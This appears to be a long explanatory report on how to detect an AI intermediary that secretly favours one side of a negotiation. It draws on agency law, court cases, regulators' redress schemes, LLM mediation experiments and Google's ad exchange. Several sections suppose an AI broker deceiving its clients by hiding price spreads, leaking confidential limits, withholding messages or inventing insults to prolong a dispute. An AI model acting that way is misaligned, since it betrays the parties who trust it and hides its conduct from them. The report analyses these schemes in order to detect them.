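# Detecting an AI intermediary that secretly works both sides of a negotiation

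## What an AI intermediary does and what it knows

An AI intermediary is an AI system through which two parties deal with each other. It may look for a price that a buyer and a seller can both accept, suggest how a separating couple could divide its property, match orders on a market, or reword the messages that two people in a dispute send each other. Most of this work requires it to learn things that each side keeps from the other, and it controls some or all of what each side hears. It could therefore work for itself, or for one party against the other, while both believe that it treats them fairly. Researchers have little direct evidence of AI systems doing this in real negotiations. Most of the relevant evidence comes from human brokers, auctions, and experiments with language models.

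In law, an agent acts on behalf of another party, called the principal. When someone sells a house through an estate agent, for example, the seller is the principal. In computing, an "AI agent" is a program that carries out tasks on its own, whether or not it represents anybody. An intermediary need not be anyone's legal agent; a mediator, for example, stands between two parties and usually represents neither. One agent can also represent both sides of the same deal, which is called dual agency and is lawful only with the required consent.

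### A sale between 80 and 120

A seller will accept no less than 80 for an item, and a buyer will pay no more than 120. These limits are their reservation prices. Rowe, in *More Terms in Negotiation*, defines the reservation point as the point at which a party's best alternative becomes preferable to continuing the negotiation. The seller may have another offer of 80, and the buyer may know of a substitute that costs 120. The 40 between the two limits is the surplus that a deal divides. Any price between the limits leaves both parties better off than no deal, and each unit added to the price moves one unit of surplus from the buyer to the seller. An honest broker who learns both limits brings the parties to 100, so each gains 20.

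Without help, the buyer and seller might not reach a deal. A seller who admits to a minimum price of 80 can expect an offer of 81, so sellers overstate their minimum and buyers understate their maximum. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) explains that both sides share the gains from openness, but only the side that opens up risks being exploited. An intermediary that both sides trust avoids this problem, because each can tell it the truth. It is then the only participant that knows both limits.

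### Four roles

A broker finds a counterparty and helps to set the price in return for a commission or a margin. It knows what one side will pay and what the other will accept. Freight is a useful example because AI already does part of the work. A freight broker sells transport to a company with goods to move (the shipper), buys it from a trucking firm (the carrier) and keeps the difference. C.H. Robinson (2026), a large logistics company, announced that hundreds of AI agents, linked by one coordinating system, now work across its shipments. Among other tasks, they quote prices in 32 seconds and secure trucks. The system therefore handles work on both the shipper's and the carrier's side, though the announcement doesn't suggest any misuse.

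Shippers and carriers in the United States have a right to review the broker's record of their transaction, according to *Transparency in Property Broker Transactions*, a proposed rule from FMCSA, the federal trucking regulator. The right is weak in practice. Carriers complain that brokers write a waiver into the contract or refuse to produce the records, FreightWaves reports. One carrier, Springfields, got its records from the broker TQL after the regulator stepped in, and said they showed that TQL had kept 44% of the shipper's payment, according to Overdrive's *FMCSA pushed TQL to drop broker transparency contract waivers*. An AI broker would have the same private view of the two prices, although that dispute was about a company's margin, not an AI system's conduct. *Broker Transparency* (Lindic and Jaroslawski, 2026) reports that a revised proposal reached the White House at the end of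 August 2026 for a review of up to 120 days.

Mediators help the parties reach a settlement but cannot impose one. Many meet each side separately in confidential sessions called caucuses. *What happens in a mediation caucus* (Ware) quotes a description of one mediator's routine, in which the lawyers sent written briefs at least a day ahead and the mediator then discussed the strengths and weaknesses of the case with each side in private. *Inside the Caucus* (Klerman and Klerman, 2015) is based on that mediator's own notes on more than 400 employment disputes. Such data are rare because mediation is almost always private. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used language models to simulate the mediation in 330 real Chinese disputes because the court database left it out to protect privacy.

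Much of a mediator's value seems to come from what they learn in private. *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, a study of human mediators, concludes that they are effective mainly because they supply information about the disputants' reservation points, and that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones.

AI systems have begun to act as intermediaries. An early one was Amica, an app backed by the Australian government that suggests how separating couples might divide money and property (Sourdin and Li, 2022, *Using artificial intelligence to help sort out divorce*). Hale and Gratch (2026) tested a newer kind in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*. In their experiment, 164 people played an online seller in a dispute over a refund, two hostile reviews and an apology, with a language model as the buyer. Each side had divided 100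 points among these issues, and the mediator could see both lists. The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its chances to speak, compared with 7% for human novices with the same information, and the sellers' messages grew less negative after it spoke. It did not significantly change how often the talks collapsed.

An exchange or an auctioneer deals with many buyers and sellers at once and sets prices by a rule. In a sealed-bid auction, the auctioneer sees every bid, while each bidder sees only its own and perhaps the result. Suppose the buyer in the example bids 120 in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. The auctioneer knows that the buyer would pay 119 if told that was the second-highest bid, even if nobody had bid it. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) draws on earlier auction theory for the general point that an auctioneer who remembers bids can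 exploit them.

Even an AI that only carries messages sees the original, while the recipient may see only the version it delivers. Some separated parents already communicate this way. On the podcast Breaking Free from Narcissistic Abuse, Sol Kennedy, the founder of the co-parenting app BestInterest, gave the example of a parent who demands a nine o'clock drop-off and threatens to go to court. The app passes on the time and removes the rest. That spares the other parent some distress, but it also removes a legal threat they might want to know about. The AI in OurFamilyWizard, another co-parenting service, has less power because it suggests calmer wording and the sender decides what to send.

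### Why parties might want an AI in the middle

One argument for AI mediators, made by Bergen and Kraus (2026) in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, is that demand for mediation far exceeds what human mediators can handle. They cite a survey of over 1,000 mediators in which 34% held no substantive talks with the parties before the session in civil cases, and 61% held none in family cases. An AI system can hold these talks privately with all parties at once. In their first trial, 38 students prepared for a quarrel between roommates, 20 of them with an AI system and 18 with a professional mediator. After eight to ten minutes of conversation, the system's estimates of what the students wanted had 36% less error than the human mediators' estimates. That skill would be just as useful to a dishonest intermediary. But the system heard only one side of the quarrel, so the trial cannot show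 what happens when a model knows both sides' secrets.

Another argument concerns markets where AI agents trade on people's behalf. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) cites early evidence that letting these agents sort out among themselves who gets what is costly. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, give an example in which two firms each choose an AI system to bargain over a contract, and one of them can add a tool that looks up market prices. When each firm acts in its own interest, both get 3.90, although another pair of choices would have given them 3.91 and 4.23. A mediator that bans the tool raises the total from 7.80 to 8.47, but the firm that loses the tool gets 3.85, slightly less than before. A mediator can therefore raise the total and still leave one side worse off. Madmon and Tennenholtz also list control over what each side learns as one of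 a mediator's powers, and in their formal model the mediator may use it for the general good or for a goal of its own.

Software also has an advantage over human brokers, who cannot prove that they have forgotten a secret. Schlegel and Sun argue that a program can commit to deleting a secret if it runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes a scheme of this kind for selling inventions, in which two AI agents inspect the invention and bargain inside the sealed area. If they reach a deal, the system releases the details and the payment together. Otherwise, it deletes everything.

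Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to a single model that both parties consult in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*. The model must keep no memory, the parties must be able to check what information flows in and out, and the model itself must be trustworthy and good enough for the task. In January 2025, they considered all these requirements only partly achievable and noted that no standard specified who should run such a system. Deletion addresses leaks after the negotiation, but the model can still favour one side during it.

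### One model, two confidential interviews

The clearest case so far of a language model receiving confidential information from both sides is Yang and Nyarko's experiment at Stanford. In January 2026, they had 344 people negotiate in pairs, by text chat, over a teacher's sale of a web domain to a small business owner. Control pairs kept whatever deal they made. In the treatment group, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then interviewed the buyer and the seller separately for three minutes each. It had access to their negotiation but not their confidential instructions, and the buyer and seller could reveal as much of those as they liked. A second GPT-4.1 module read both interviews and drafted a revised deal, which replaced the first only if both parties accepted it.

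People have more reason to be candid once the price is fixed. While the price is still open, a buyer with a product launch coming up hides the deadline, because a seller who knew about it could hold out for more. After the price is fixed, the buyer can mention the deadline safely, and the seller can admit to wanting a quick sale.

Both parties accepted the revision in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). Average satisfaction with the final deal was 5.64 on a seven-point scale, against 4.90 in the control group. The model left the price alone in 73 pairs and lowered it in the other two. It added terms about payment, timing and the transfer of the domain. Only 12 pairs had written any terms besides the price into their own agreements. Some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention people received in an interview or from the promise of a "win-win" offer, since the control group had neither.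 The experiment measured how people felt about their deals but not what the deals were worth.

The double veto limits the harm that a bad proposal can do, because each party already has a deal and can keep it if they think the new one is worse. But the parties see only the proposal the model makes, not the others it could have made. In the earlier sale at 100, closing within a week might be worth 6 to the seller and cost the buyer 1. A quick close at any price between 94 and 99 would then make both better off. At 98.50 the seller gains 4.50 and the buyer 0.50, and at 94.50 the gains are reversed. Both parties would accept either proposal, so an intermediary that knew their preferences could choose between the two for its own reasons.

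A veto also can't take back a secret that the intermediary has leaked. Yang and Nyarko suggest that people accepted so readily because they saw the system as neutral, and a dishonest system would benefit from the same trust. Most brokered sales also lack the earlier agreement that protected the people in this experiment. Without a deal to fall back on, the buyer's veto guarantees only a price of 120 or less, and the seller's only a price of 80 or more.

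### The same sale, dishonestly brokered

That leaves a dishonest intermediary plenty of room:

- The broker quotes 115 to the buyer and 85 to the seller. Both agree, and the broker keeps 30 of the 40 units of surplus.
- The seller secretly pays the broker to steer the price to 118. The buyer gains 2 from the deal, and the seller gains 38 less the payment.
- The buyer offers a quick close in return for a price of 95, which the seller would gladly take. The broker, whose commission rises with the price, never mentions it.
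- The sale turns into a dispute, and the intermediary bills by the round. The buyer objects mildly to a clause, the intermediary reports an insult, and the angry seller asks for another round.

The two price schemes are double-dealing, in which the broker secretly uses both sides' trust to benefit itself or one of them. Leaving out the quick close is selective relaying, which is passing on only part of what someone said in order to steer the listener. The invented insult is manufactured escalation, in which the intermediary makes a conflict worse than the parties' own positions would.

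An honest intermediary can produce results that look much like those of one secretly working both sides. The price may reach 118 because a rival buyer has offered 117. A dealer that openly buys at 85 and resells at 115, at its own risk, is running an ordinary business. A mediator may leave out a remark because the person who made it asked the mediator to. An AI system can also harden a dispute by being too agreeable. In Bergen and Kraus's first trial, students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important after talking to the AI, and as less important after talking to a human mediator. The AI had affirmed what students said about twice as often as the human mediator had. Changes to its instructions brought that rate down to the human level.

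A test that flags an honest intermediary as dishonest has produced a false positive. Even a fairly good test can produce many false positives when dishonesty is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 intermediaries cheat, and a test catches 9 of them but also flags one in ten of the honest ones. The test flags 108 intermediaries, and 99 of them are honest.

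## Acting for both sides with and without consent

Dual agency is often legal, and the parties may want it because one broker who represents both of them can cost less than two. In the sale between 80 and 120, a broker who tells both parties about the arrangement and then proposes 100 wrongs neither. The arrangement becomes a problem when one party doesn't know about the second client, or about a payment from the other side. Because serving both sides doesn't prove double-dealing, an investigator also has to find out who paid the intermediary and what each party knew when they agreed to the arrangement.

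Courts and regulators made the rules on acting for both sides with people and companies in mind. The rules suggest which records would expose a dishonest AI intermediary, but they leave some basic questions open, such as who the agent is when software does the work.

### What an agent owes a client

US courts often follow the Restatement of Agency, a summary of case law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains its main rules. An agent who has agreed to act under a principal's control owes that principal a fiduciary duty, which means acting loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. The Restatement also contains narrower duties, and a broker who broke them in the earlier sale would leave different traces.

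| Duty | A breach in the sale between 80 and 120 | Where the evidence might be |
|---|---|---|
| Take no material benefit from a third party through the position | The seller pays the buyer's broker 10 to get a high price | A fee agreement, or the seller's bank records |
| Do not deal with the principal on behalf of an adverse party | The buyer's broker is also working for the seller | Two contracts with the same broker for one sale |
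| Do not use or pass on the principal's confidential information for anyone else's purposes | The broker tells the seller that the buyer would pay 120 | Messages, or a sudden rise in the seller's demand |
| Make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts they would want | The seller's broker never mentions the buyer's offer of a quick close | A message that came in, with no matching message going out |
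| Keep accounts of the principal's money and show them to the principal | The buyer pays 115, the seller receives 85, and the accounts omit the gap | The two payments, side by side |

The broker or the other party holds most of this evidence. The buyer can see a price of 115 but not the 85 the seller received.

A principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise breach the agent's duties of loyalty. The consent is valid only if the agent acts in good faith and discloses every material fact that it knows, or should know, would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The consent must also cover a specific transaction, or a type of transaction that the principal could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. A clause in an app's terms of service allowing "payments from partners" would probably not be valid consent if the app then took a large fee from the other side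 of a particular sale.

An agent for both sides must deal fairly with each, tell each that it also represents the other, and disclose any other facts that would reasonably affect their judgment, unless they have made clear that they don't want to know. The seller's minimum of 80 would certainly affect the buyer's judgment, so the rule, read literally, requires the broker in the example to disclose it, even though the seller revealed it in confidence. The parties can avoid this conflict by agreeing in advance that the broker will keep both limits private. California law makes this the default in home sales. A dual agent may not tell the buyer that the seller would take less than the asking price, or tell the seller that the buyer would pay more than the offer, without the client's express permission.

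A broker's silence about a material fact can therefore violate the broker's duty or fulfill it, depending on what the parties agreed. A program that searched an intermediary's messages for withheld facts would flag many honest brokers unless it also had the consent forms.

### A hotel and a hidden €10 million

The UK Supreme Court's *FHR European Ventures LLP and others v Cedar Capital Partners LLC* (2014) concerned a buyer's agent that took money from the seller. A group of investors bought the company that owned the Monte Carlo Grand Hotel for €211.5 million on 22 December 2004. Cedar, a hotel consultancy, negotiated the purchase for them and also had an "Exclusive Brokerage Agreement" with the seller. McNair International's *UK Supreme Court Rules in Bribery Case* dates that agreement to 24 September 2004. Under it, the seller paid Cedar €10 million, or 4.7% of the price, about two weeks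 after the sale.

The investors sued in November 2009, almost five years after the payment. By the time of the trial, the main issue was whether Cedar had properly disclosed the agreement to them. The agents argued that the investors had known about the commission, and counterclaimed for further sums, according to *FHR European Ventures Llp and Others v Mankarious and Others* (2011), a summary of the High Court case. The judge found that Cedar had not properly disclosed the agreement, and ordered it to pay the investors €10 million.

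By the time the case reached the UK Supreme Court, only the remedy was in dispute. Cedar accepted that it had to pay an equivalent sum, but the investors argued that the €10 million itself had belonged to them from the start. The court agreed. Ownership matters if an agent goes bankrupt, because the principal then comes ahead of the agent's ordinary creditors. It also matters if the agent has spent the money, because the principal can claim whatever the money bought. One of the court's reasons was that a secret commission will very often have made the deal worse for the principal. A seller willing to hand €10 million to the buyer's agent might have accepted a lower price, and the investors did not have to prove that this seller would have.

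The court also restated the rule that an agent acting for two principals with potentially conflicting interests needs the informed consent of both. Acting without that consent is wrong whether or not anyone can prove that the agent favoured one principal, so it is easier to establish than a biased negotiation. An investigator needs the two contracts or the payment, and a reliable record of what the agent disclosed. Cedar's case shows that disclosure can be the hardest of these to settle. A complete log of an AI broker's messages could settle it quickly if the parties could trust that nobody had altered the log.

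Sometimes an insider supplies the evidence. In a case from 1891, the manager of Salford's gasworks advised his employer on bids to supply coal. A coal merchant agreed to pay him a shilling for every ton the gasworks bought on his advice, and raised the price of the coal by a shilling a ton to cover it. When Salford found out, it settled with the manager in return for his help in suing the suppliers. With an AI broker, the insider could be an employee of the company that runs it, who may know about a side payment.

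### Car dealers who arrange the loan

Many intermediaries are not fiduciaries. The UK Supreme Court's decision in *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (1 August 2025) dealt with car dealers who arranged finance for their customers. In a typical deal, the dealer collects details of the customer's income and gets an offer from a lender. The dealer sells the car to the lender, the customer pays the lender in instalments, and the lender pays the dealer a commission. The customer usually never speaks to the lender.

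Three customers sued over four such deals:

| Deal | Credit | Commission | Share of credit | What the paperwork disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopcraft, 2014 | £8,280 | £183.26 | 2.2% | Nothing |
| Wrench, 2015 | £5,995 | £179.85 | 3.0% | A clause that a commission "may be payable" |
| Wrench, 2017 | £8,750 | £408.98 | 4.7% | The same clause |
| Johnson, 2017 | £6,399 | £1,650.95 | 25.8% | The same clause, and a similar line in a form from the dealer |

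In Wrench's second deal, the lender let the dealer choose any interest rate from 3.25% to 8.25%. The dealer chose 4.32%. Part of its commission depended on how far the rate exceeded the minimum, so it earned more when its own customer paid a higher rate. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates consumer lending in the UK, banned this kind of commission in motor finance from 2021.

The customers argued that the commissions were bribes or secret profits, and the Court of Appeal agreed in October 2024. The Supreme Court reversed. In English law a payment to an intermediary is a bribe only if the intermediary owes the customer a fiduciary duty, and the court held that these dealers did not. Acting as an intermediary does not by itself settle whether someone owes that duty. The court reasoned that each dealer was selling the car, and no reasonable onlooker would have thought it had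 given up its own interest in a profitable sale. Wrench testified that both dealers had promised to find him the best rate or terms. The judges compared such help to a wine waiter's advice, which may be useful to the diner without being a promise of selfless loyalty.

The customers' lawyer proposed treating the dealer as an ordinary seller while negotiating the price of the car, and as the customer's loyal helper while finding the loan. The court rejected this split because the sale depended on the loan. If the customer disliked the finance offer, the dealer might have to cut the price.

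The judges left open the possibility that a duty of loyalty might arise in other cases, where a service only makes sense if the provider puts their own interests aside. A neutral AI mediator might qualify, since the parties tell it their limits on the understanding that it has no stake in the price. A chatbot that arranges finance on a car dealer's website is much more like the dealers in this case.

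The court reduced the number of intermediaries who need consent, but made valid consent harder to get for the rest. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025) explains that an intermediary that owes a fiduciary duty must disclose all the material facts about a payment. The court held that an earlier ruling was wrong to treat partial disclosure as enough to prevent a payment from being a bribe.

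Johnson won anyway, under a consumer law that lets courts reopen an unfair credit agreement. The commission came to 55% of the total he was charged for the credit. The dealer had also given him a form in which it listed 22 lenders and promised him the product that best met his needs. But the dealer's contract with the lender FirstRand required it to offer every customer to FirstRand first. None of Johnson's papers could have alerted him to this. He learned the amount of the commission from his solicitors, and testified that he had always thought dealers made their money on the cars. The court awarded him the commission with interest, although he had signed the documents without reading them.

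Under that law, once a borrower alleges unfairness, the lender has to prove that the relationship was fair. This helps because in all these cases the party who suspects something does not have the records. A similar rule for AI intermediaries would give their operators a strong reason to keep good logs.

### From one case to 12 million

After the ruling, the FCA set up a compensation scheme for loans made between April 2007 and November 2024. The FCA's *Millions of car finance customers to get payouts this year* (2026) lists three arrangements that can qualify a borrower if nobody clearly told them about it:

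- The dealer or broker could raise the interest rate to earn more commission.
- The commission was at least 39% of the cost of the credit and 10% of the loan.
- One lender had an exclusive deal or the right of first refusal.

There are exceptions, such as for very small commissions. The FCA counts 12.1 million eligible agreements and expects lenders to pay about £7.5 billion if three-quarters of eligible borrowers claim.

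These tests resemble how a detector of dishonest intermediaries would screen a large set of past deals. They replace the hard question of whether a dealer was disloyal with a few facts that a lender can look up. This shortcut misses some cases. Hopcraft's dealer told her nothing about its commission, but the payment was only about 7% of her interest charges, far below the threshold for a high commission. By contrast, Wrench's second deal could qualify under the first test even though the commission was a small share of his loan, because the dealer had a reason to raise his rate.

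A borrower could not apply any of the three tests alone, because the commission formula and the exclusive deal appear only in contracts between the dealer and the lender. The scheme is also in doubt. In July 2026 a tribunal suspended parts of it after a legal challenge, and lenders do not have to pay for now. Wraight (2026) reports in *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended* that the hearing will run from 16 February to 3 March 2027.

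### Estate agents

Most people encounter dual agency when they buy or sell a home. In the United States, the rules differ by state. Florida forbids real estate agents from fully representing both sides, but allows a "transaction broker" to give each side limited help. New York allows dual agency if both clients consent in writing, on a form explaining that they give up their right to undivided loyalty. The broker must keep the signed form for three years, so an investigator can check whether it exists and when the clients signed it, but not whether the agent later told the seller the highest price the buyer would pay.

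Demand for these arrangements may be growing. In *The 2-track conversation every real estate agent needs*, a column for estate agents, Davis (2026) reports that since recent rule changes more buyers have approached the seller's agent directly, hoping to avoid paying two fees. Davis advises agents to be honest with these buyers about the drawbacks.

Some evidence suggests that disclosing dual agency changes the outcome of a sale. Gardiner, Heisler and colleagues (2007), in *The Impact of Dual Agency*, studied home sales in Hawaii, which began to require full disclosure of dual agency in 1984. Dual agency lowered sale prices by about 8% before the law and by 1.4% after it. Homes with a dual agent also sold faster in both periods. An agent who collects both halves of the commission has a good reason to close quickly at a price the buyer likes, and sellers who know about the arrangement can push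 back. But the housing market may have changed in other ways around 1984. Homes sold through a dual agent may also differ from other homes, so a low price on one such sale is weak evidence of disloyalty.

Agents may also serve clients who compete with each other. In *Kelly v Cooper*, a Privy Council case that the UK Supreme Court cited in the motor finance ruling, an estate agent was selling competing properties for different owners. The Privy Council held that the agent was entitled to do this and to keep each owner's information from the others, because estate agents normally work this way. The same argument would be stronger for an AI broker with thousands of clients, who could hardly expect it to share all the information it held.

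### Stockbrokers

Securities law relies less on loyalty and more on records. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, requires "best execution", meaning that a broker must use reasonable diligence to find the best market for a customer's order, so that the price is as favourable as conditions allow. The broker must also send the customer a written confirmation of each trade stating whether it acted for the customer, for someone else, for both, or for itself, so a broker acting for both sides has to disclose this every time. Brokers must keep their business messages and a record of each order, including when it arrived and the price at which they executed it, for at least three years.

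An investigator can compare these records with the prices available elsewhere at the same moment. In December 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a case of this kind against Robinhood, a broker that charged its customers no commission. Trading firms paid Robinhood to send them its customers' orders. The SEC found that customers got worse prices than other brokers would have given them, and that this cost them $34.1 million even after subtracting the commissions they had saved. Robinhood paid $65 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The evidence included Robinhood's own comparison of its prices with those of its competitors.

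The method works well for shares because thousands of identical ones are traded every minute. Nobody can look up the right price for a used web domain or a divorce settlement. For an AI broker handling deals like these, the duty to record what it received and sent would be useful, but a best-price rule would be hard to check.

### When the broker is software

In US law, a computer program cannot be an agent, even when it acts as an intermediary, as Kleinberger (2011) notes in a textbook on agency law. An agent's duties therefore fall on a person or a company, if they fall on anyone. The obvious candidate is the company that runs the AI system and offers its services to both parties. If a seller sets up the system for its own sales, the system is more like the seller's employee, and the buyer can expect honesty from it but not loyalty.

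Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. But the law does not create a duty of loyalty. Someone who sues over a biased AI broker still has to show that the company undertook to act for them, and the company may deny this in its terms of service. The motor finance ruling suggests that an English court would look at the whole commercial setting as well as the contract. A claim against a company that advertises a neutral broker but disclaims loyalty in the small print would be a difficult case.

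The law generally treats a principal as knowing what its agent learns on the job. A US federal appeals court called this rule axiomatic, according to the American Law Institute. The rule does not cover facts that the agent has a duty to someone else to keep secret. For example, if a seller confides a minimum price of 80 to a broker it shares with the buyer, the buyer does not count as knowing it.

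All this assumes that the agent can know things. If only a language model processed the buyer's limit, it is unclear whether the company that runs the model knew the limit. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced a simpler version of this question in 2020, in *Quoine v B2C2*, after trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side had known that the other was making a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer of the trading software had known. That made sense because the software followed fixed rules that the programmer had written. Nobody writes the rules by which a language model chooses its words, so the programmer's knowledge is a poorer guide to what the model will do.

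Under the Restatement, an agent who seeks consent must disclose the facts it *should* know as well as those it does know. A company that runs an AI broker could test whether the model favours whichever party pays the fees. If it never ran the test, a court might still decide that the company should have known the result. Such a ruling would also discourage companies from avoiding these tests to stay ignorant.

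### One company behind both agents

When the buyer and the seller use separate AI agents supplied by the same company, whether that company is a dual agent probably depends on what it does for them. If it only licenses a model to two independent firms, which build their own agents and keep their own data, it resembles a telephone company whose lines carry both halves of a negotiation. If it runs both agents, promises each user the best deal and can read both conversations, it looks much more like a broker. Google has long supplied tools to both buyers and sellers of online advertising, so a technology company serving both sides is not hypothetical.

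The nearest precedent may be *Horiike v Coldwell Banker*, a 2016 California Supreme Court case about the sale of a house in Malibu. The buyer and the seller had separate salespeople from different offices of the same firm. The seller's salesperson had advertised a living area of about 15,000 square feet. While planning work on the house, the buyer later noticed that the building permit seemed to contradict this figure. The firm was a dual agent, and the court held that the seller's salesperson shared its duty to the buyer, including the duty to disclose facts that affected the value of the house, even though the buyer had a separate salesperson.

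By the same reasoning, a company that runs both AI agents would not escape its duties by giving them different names. But the analogy is imperfect because Coldwell Banker was a licensed broker with duties set by California statute, while an AI company may be neither licensed nor anyone's legal agent. A buyer dealing with such a company would want to know whether the two agents share a memory, who can read their conversations, and whether the company earns more from one result than another. The buyer's agent cannot answer these questions reliably because it may not have access to the company systems and contracts that contain the answers.

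### Loyalty to users and to shareholders

Legal scholars have argued for years about whether technology companies can be loyal to their users. One of them, Jack Balkin, proposed treating some of these companies as "information fiduciaries", which would have to handle people's data with the loyalty that a doctor or lawyer owes a client. Yang and Nyarko applied the term to the AI system in their experiment, which they said owed duties to both the buyer and the seller.

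Lina Khan and David Pozen attacked the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). As Yang and Nyarko summarise it, they mainly object that a for-profit platform that makes money from its users' data cannot be loyal to those users and also meet its duty to its shareholders. Khan and Pozen also feared that lawmakers who had declared platforms to be fiduciaries might feel less need for regulation that changes how the platforms make money.

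Andrew Tuch replied in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) that fiduciary law routinely deals with people who serve several principals. He also argued that the objection confuses a company's duties with those of its managers. The managers owe duties to the company and its shareholders, while the company would owe a separate duty to its users. Managers would not betray shareholders by obeying a law on loyalty to users, just as they do not betray them by paying the wages the company owes its staff.

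Tuch's reply deals with the claim that the two duties are legally incompatible, but it is less reassuring about behaviour. Workers will soon complain if a company fails to pay their wages, while a user whose broker quietly favours the other side may never find out. FirstRand's standard terms required car dealers to tell customers early on that a commission might be payable, but the judge at Wrench's trial found that neither of his dealers had drawn his attention to it.

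Yang and Nyarko think the objection has less force for a system like theirs, which serves two individuals in a single transaction and does not make money from their information. That is true of their experiment, but a commercial version would need income. If its operator charged a percentage of the price, the operator would gain from high prices. If one party was a large company that used the system every week and the other was a consumer who would use it once, the operator would have a reason to please the company.

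Changing how intermediaries earn their money, as Khan and Pozen prefer, also helps with detection. When the FCA banned commissions that rose with the customer's interest rate, it removed dealers' reason to raise the rate, whether or not they owed anyone loyalty. An auditor can check compliance by reading the commission formula, without working out why a dealer chose a particular rate.

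## Double-dealing: different terms for each side

An intermediary is double-dealing when both sides trust it to treat them as it said it would, it departs from what it told at least one of them, the departure benefits the intermediary or a side it favours, and it hides the departure from whoever loses by it. If any of these four conditions is missing, the conduct may still be harsh or even illegal, but it is a different problem that requires different evidence.

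### Spreads, leaks and payments

Suppose the broker in the sale between 80 and 120 has promised both parties one fair price. Two schemes from the earlier list would break that promise: the hidden spread (115 to the buyer, 85 to the seller) and the hidden payment, here 10 from a seller who wants a price of 118. The broker can also leak the buyer's limit to the seller, who then holds out for 118. Leaving aside the broker's ordinary fee, the 40 units of surplus end up in different hands:

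| | Buyer gains | Seller gains | Broker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest deal at 100 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Hidden spread, 115 and 85 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Leaked limit, price of 118 | 2 | 38 | 0 |
| Hidden payment of 10, price of 118 | 2 | 28 | 10 |

With a hidden spread, the buyer pays more than the seller receives, but the two amounts match when the broker leaks information to the seller instead. The seller has no reason to complain, and the broker's only reward may be handling the seller's next sale. The leak may not even contain a number, since a hint like "I'd hold firm for another day" gives the seller most of what they need. A hidden payment to the broker leaves a money trail, as in the cases on secret commissions, but the buyer can't see it.

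### Hard cases

A dealer who openly buys at 85 and resells at 115 makes the same 30 as a broker who hides the spread, but the dealer never promised the seller the buyer's price. If the dealer instead says "I just pass on the offer and take 2%", the same trade at the same prices becomes double-dealing.

A mediator can honestly urge both sides in private to concede. Suppose each side in a lawsuit thinks it has a 70% chance of winning. A mediator who thinks the odds are even can truthfully tell each side that it is too optimistic. But telling each side that it will probably lose misleads at least one of them. If the mediator's fee or reputation depends on getting settlements, this case meets all four conditions. Someone who could read both private conversations would check whether one person could sincerely believe everything the mediator said.

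A language model may also harm one side by accident. It might mix up two numbers and tell the seller the buyer's limit. The buyer loses as much as they would from a deliberate leak, but nobody planned it, and the next mistake may hurt the seller. If the mistakes nearly always help whichever side pays the operator, an accident becomes a less convincing explanation, even if no engineer asked for that result. An operator that discovers this bias, says nothing and keeps advertising a neutral broker is double-dealing, whatever the model intended.

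### How Google's advertising auction worked

Google's advertising business is a well-documented example of an automated intermediary with clients on both sides. It supplies tools to publishers (websites with advertising space to sell) and to advertisers, and runs an exchange where they trade. The system follows rules and statistical models that Google's engineers built, and doesn't negotiate in words. The case is therefore evidence of how a company can use an automated intermediary, but provides little evidence of what a language model would do on its own initiative.

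In simplified form, a sale went like this:

1. Someone opens a web page. The publisher's ad server, usually Google's DFP, looks for an advertisement to fill a slot.
2. DFP asks Google's exchange, AdX, for an offer, and AdX invites bids from the tools that advertisers use.
3. One of these tools is Google Ads, then called AdWords. It runs a contest among its own advertisers and bids in AdX for them.
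4. AdX picks the highest bid, keeps about 20% of the price and offers the rest to the publisher.
5. DFP compares this offer with any others and fills the slot.

Until 2019, AdX ran second-price auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, or the publisher's minimum price if that is higher. This encourages advertisers to bid what the slot is worth to them, because a high bid doesn't by itself raise the price they pay.

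Publishers had few alternatives to DFP. The court's 2025 ruling cited an estimate that Google served 91% of publisher ad server impressions (individual showings of an ad) worldwide in 2022, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Judge Rejects Google AdX Sale, Orders Access for Rivals* (2026). Publishers relied on DFP to get a good price for their ad space, but Google earned more if AdX made the sale.

DFP gave AdX two advantages over other exchanges. "First Look" let AdX buy a slot before the others could bid. Publishers tried to get around this with header bidding, in which code on the page collects offers from several exchanges before DFP is involved. But DFP then passed the best of these offers to AdX as the price to beat, which was called "Last Look". If a rival exchange offered $5.00 for a thousand impressions, AdX could win with $5.01, while the rival had to bid without knowing what AdX would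 bid. According to the trade news site PPC Land (2026), Index Exchange, a rival now suing Google, compares this to opening the envelope with the winning bid and then bidding last.

### A cut that changed from sale to sale

Dynamic revenue sharing made Last Look more powerful by letting AdX take a smaller cut when that would win the sale. AdX normally kept 20%, which sometimes left the publisher with less than a rival exchange was offering. According to the complaints against Google, a later version made up for the smaller cuts by taking larger ones on sales that AdX would win easily.

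Suppose AdX has a buyer willing to pay $6 for each of two slots. A rival exchange offers the publisher $5 for slot A and $3 for slot B.

| | Fixed cut of 20% | Changing cut |
|---|---|---|
| Slot A | The rival wins, and the publisher gets $5.00 | AdX takes 16% and wins, and the publisher gets $5.04 |
| Slot B | AdX wins, and the publisher gets $4.80 | AdX takes 24% and wins, and the publisher gets $4.56 |
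| Publisher's total | $9.80 | $9.60 |
| AdX's total | $1.20 | $2.40 |

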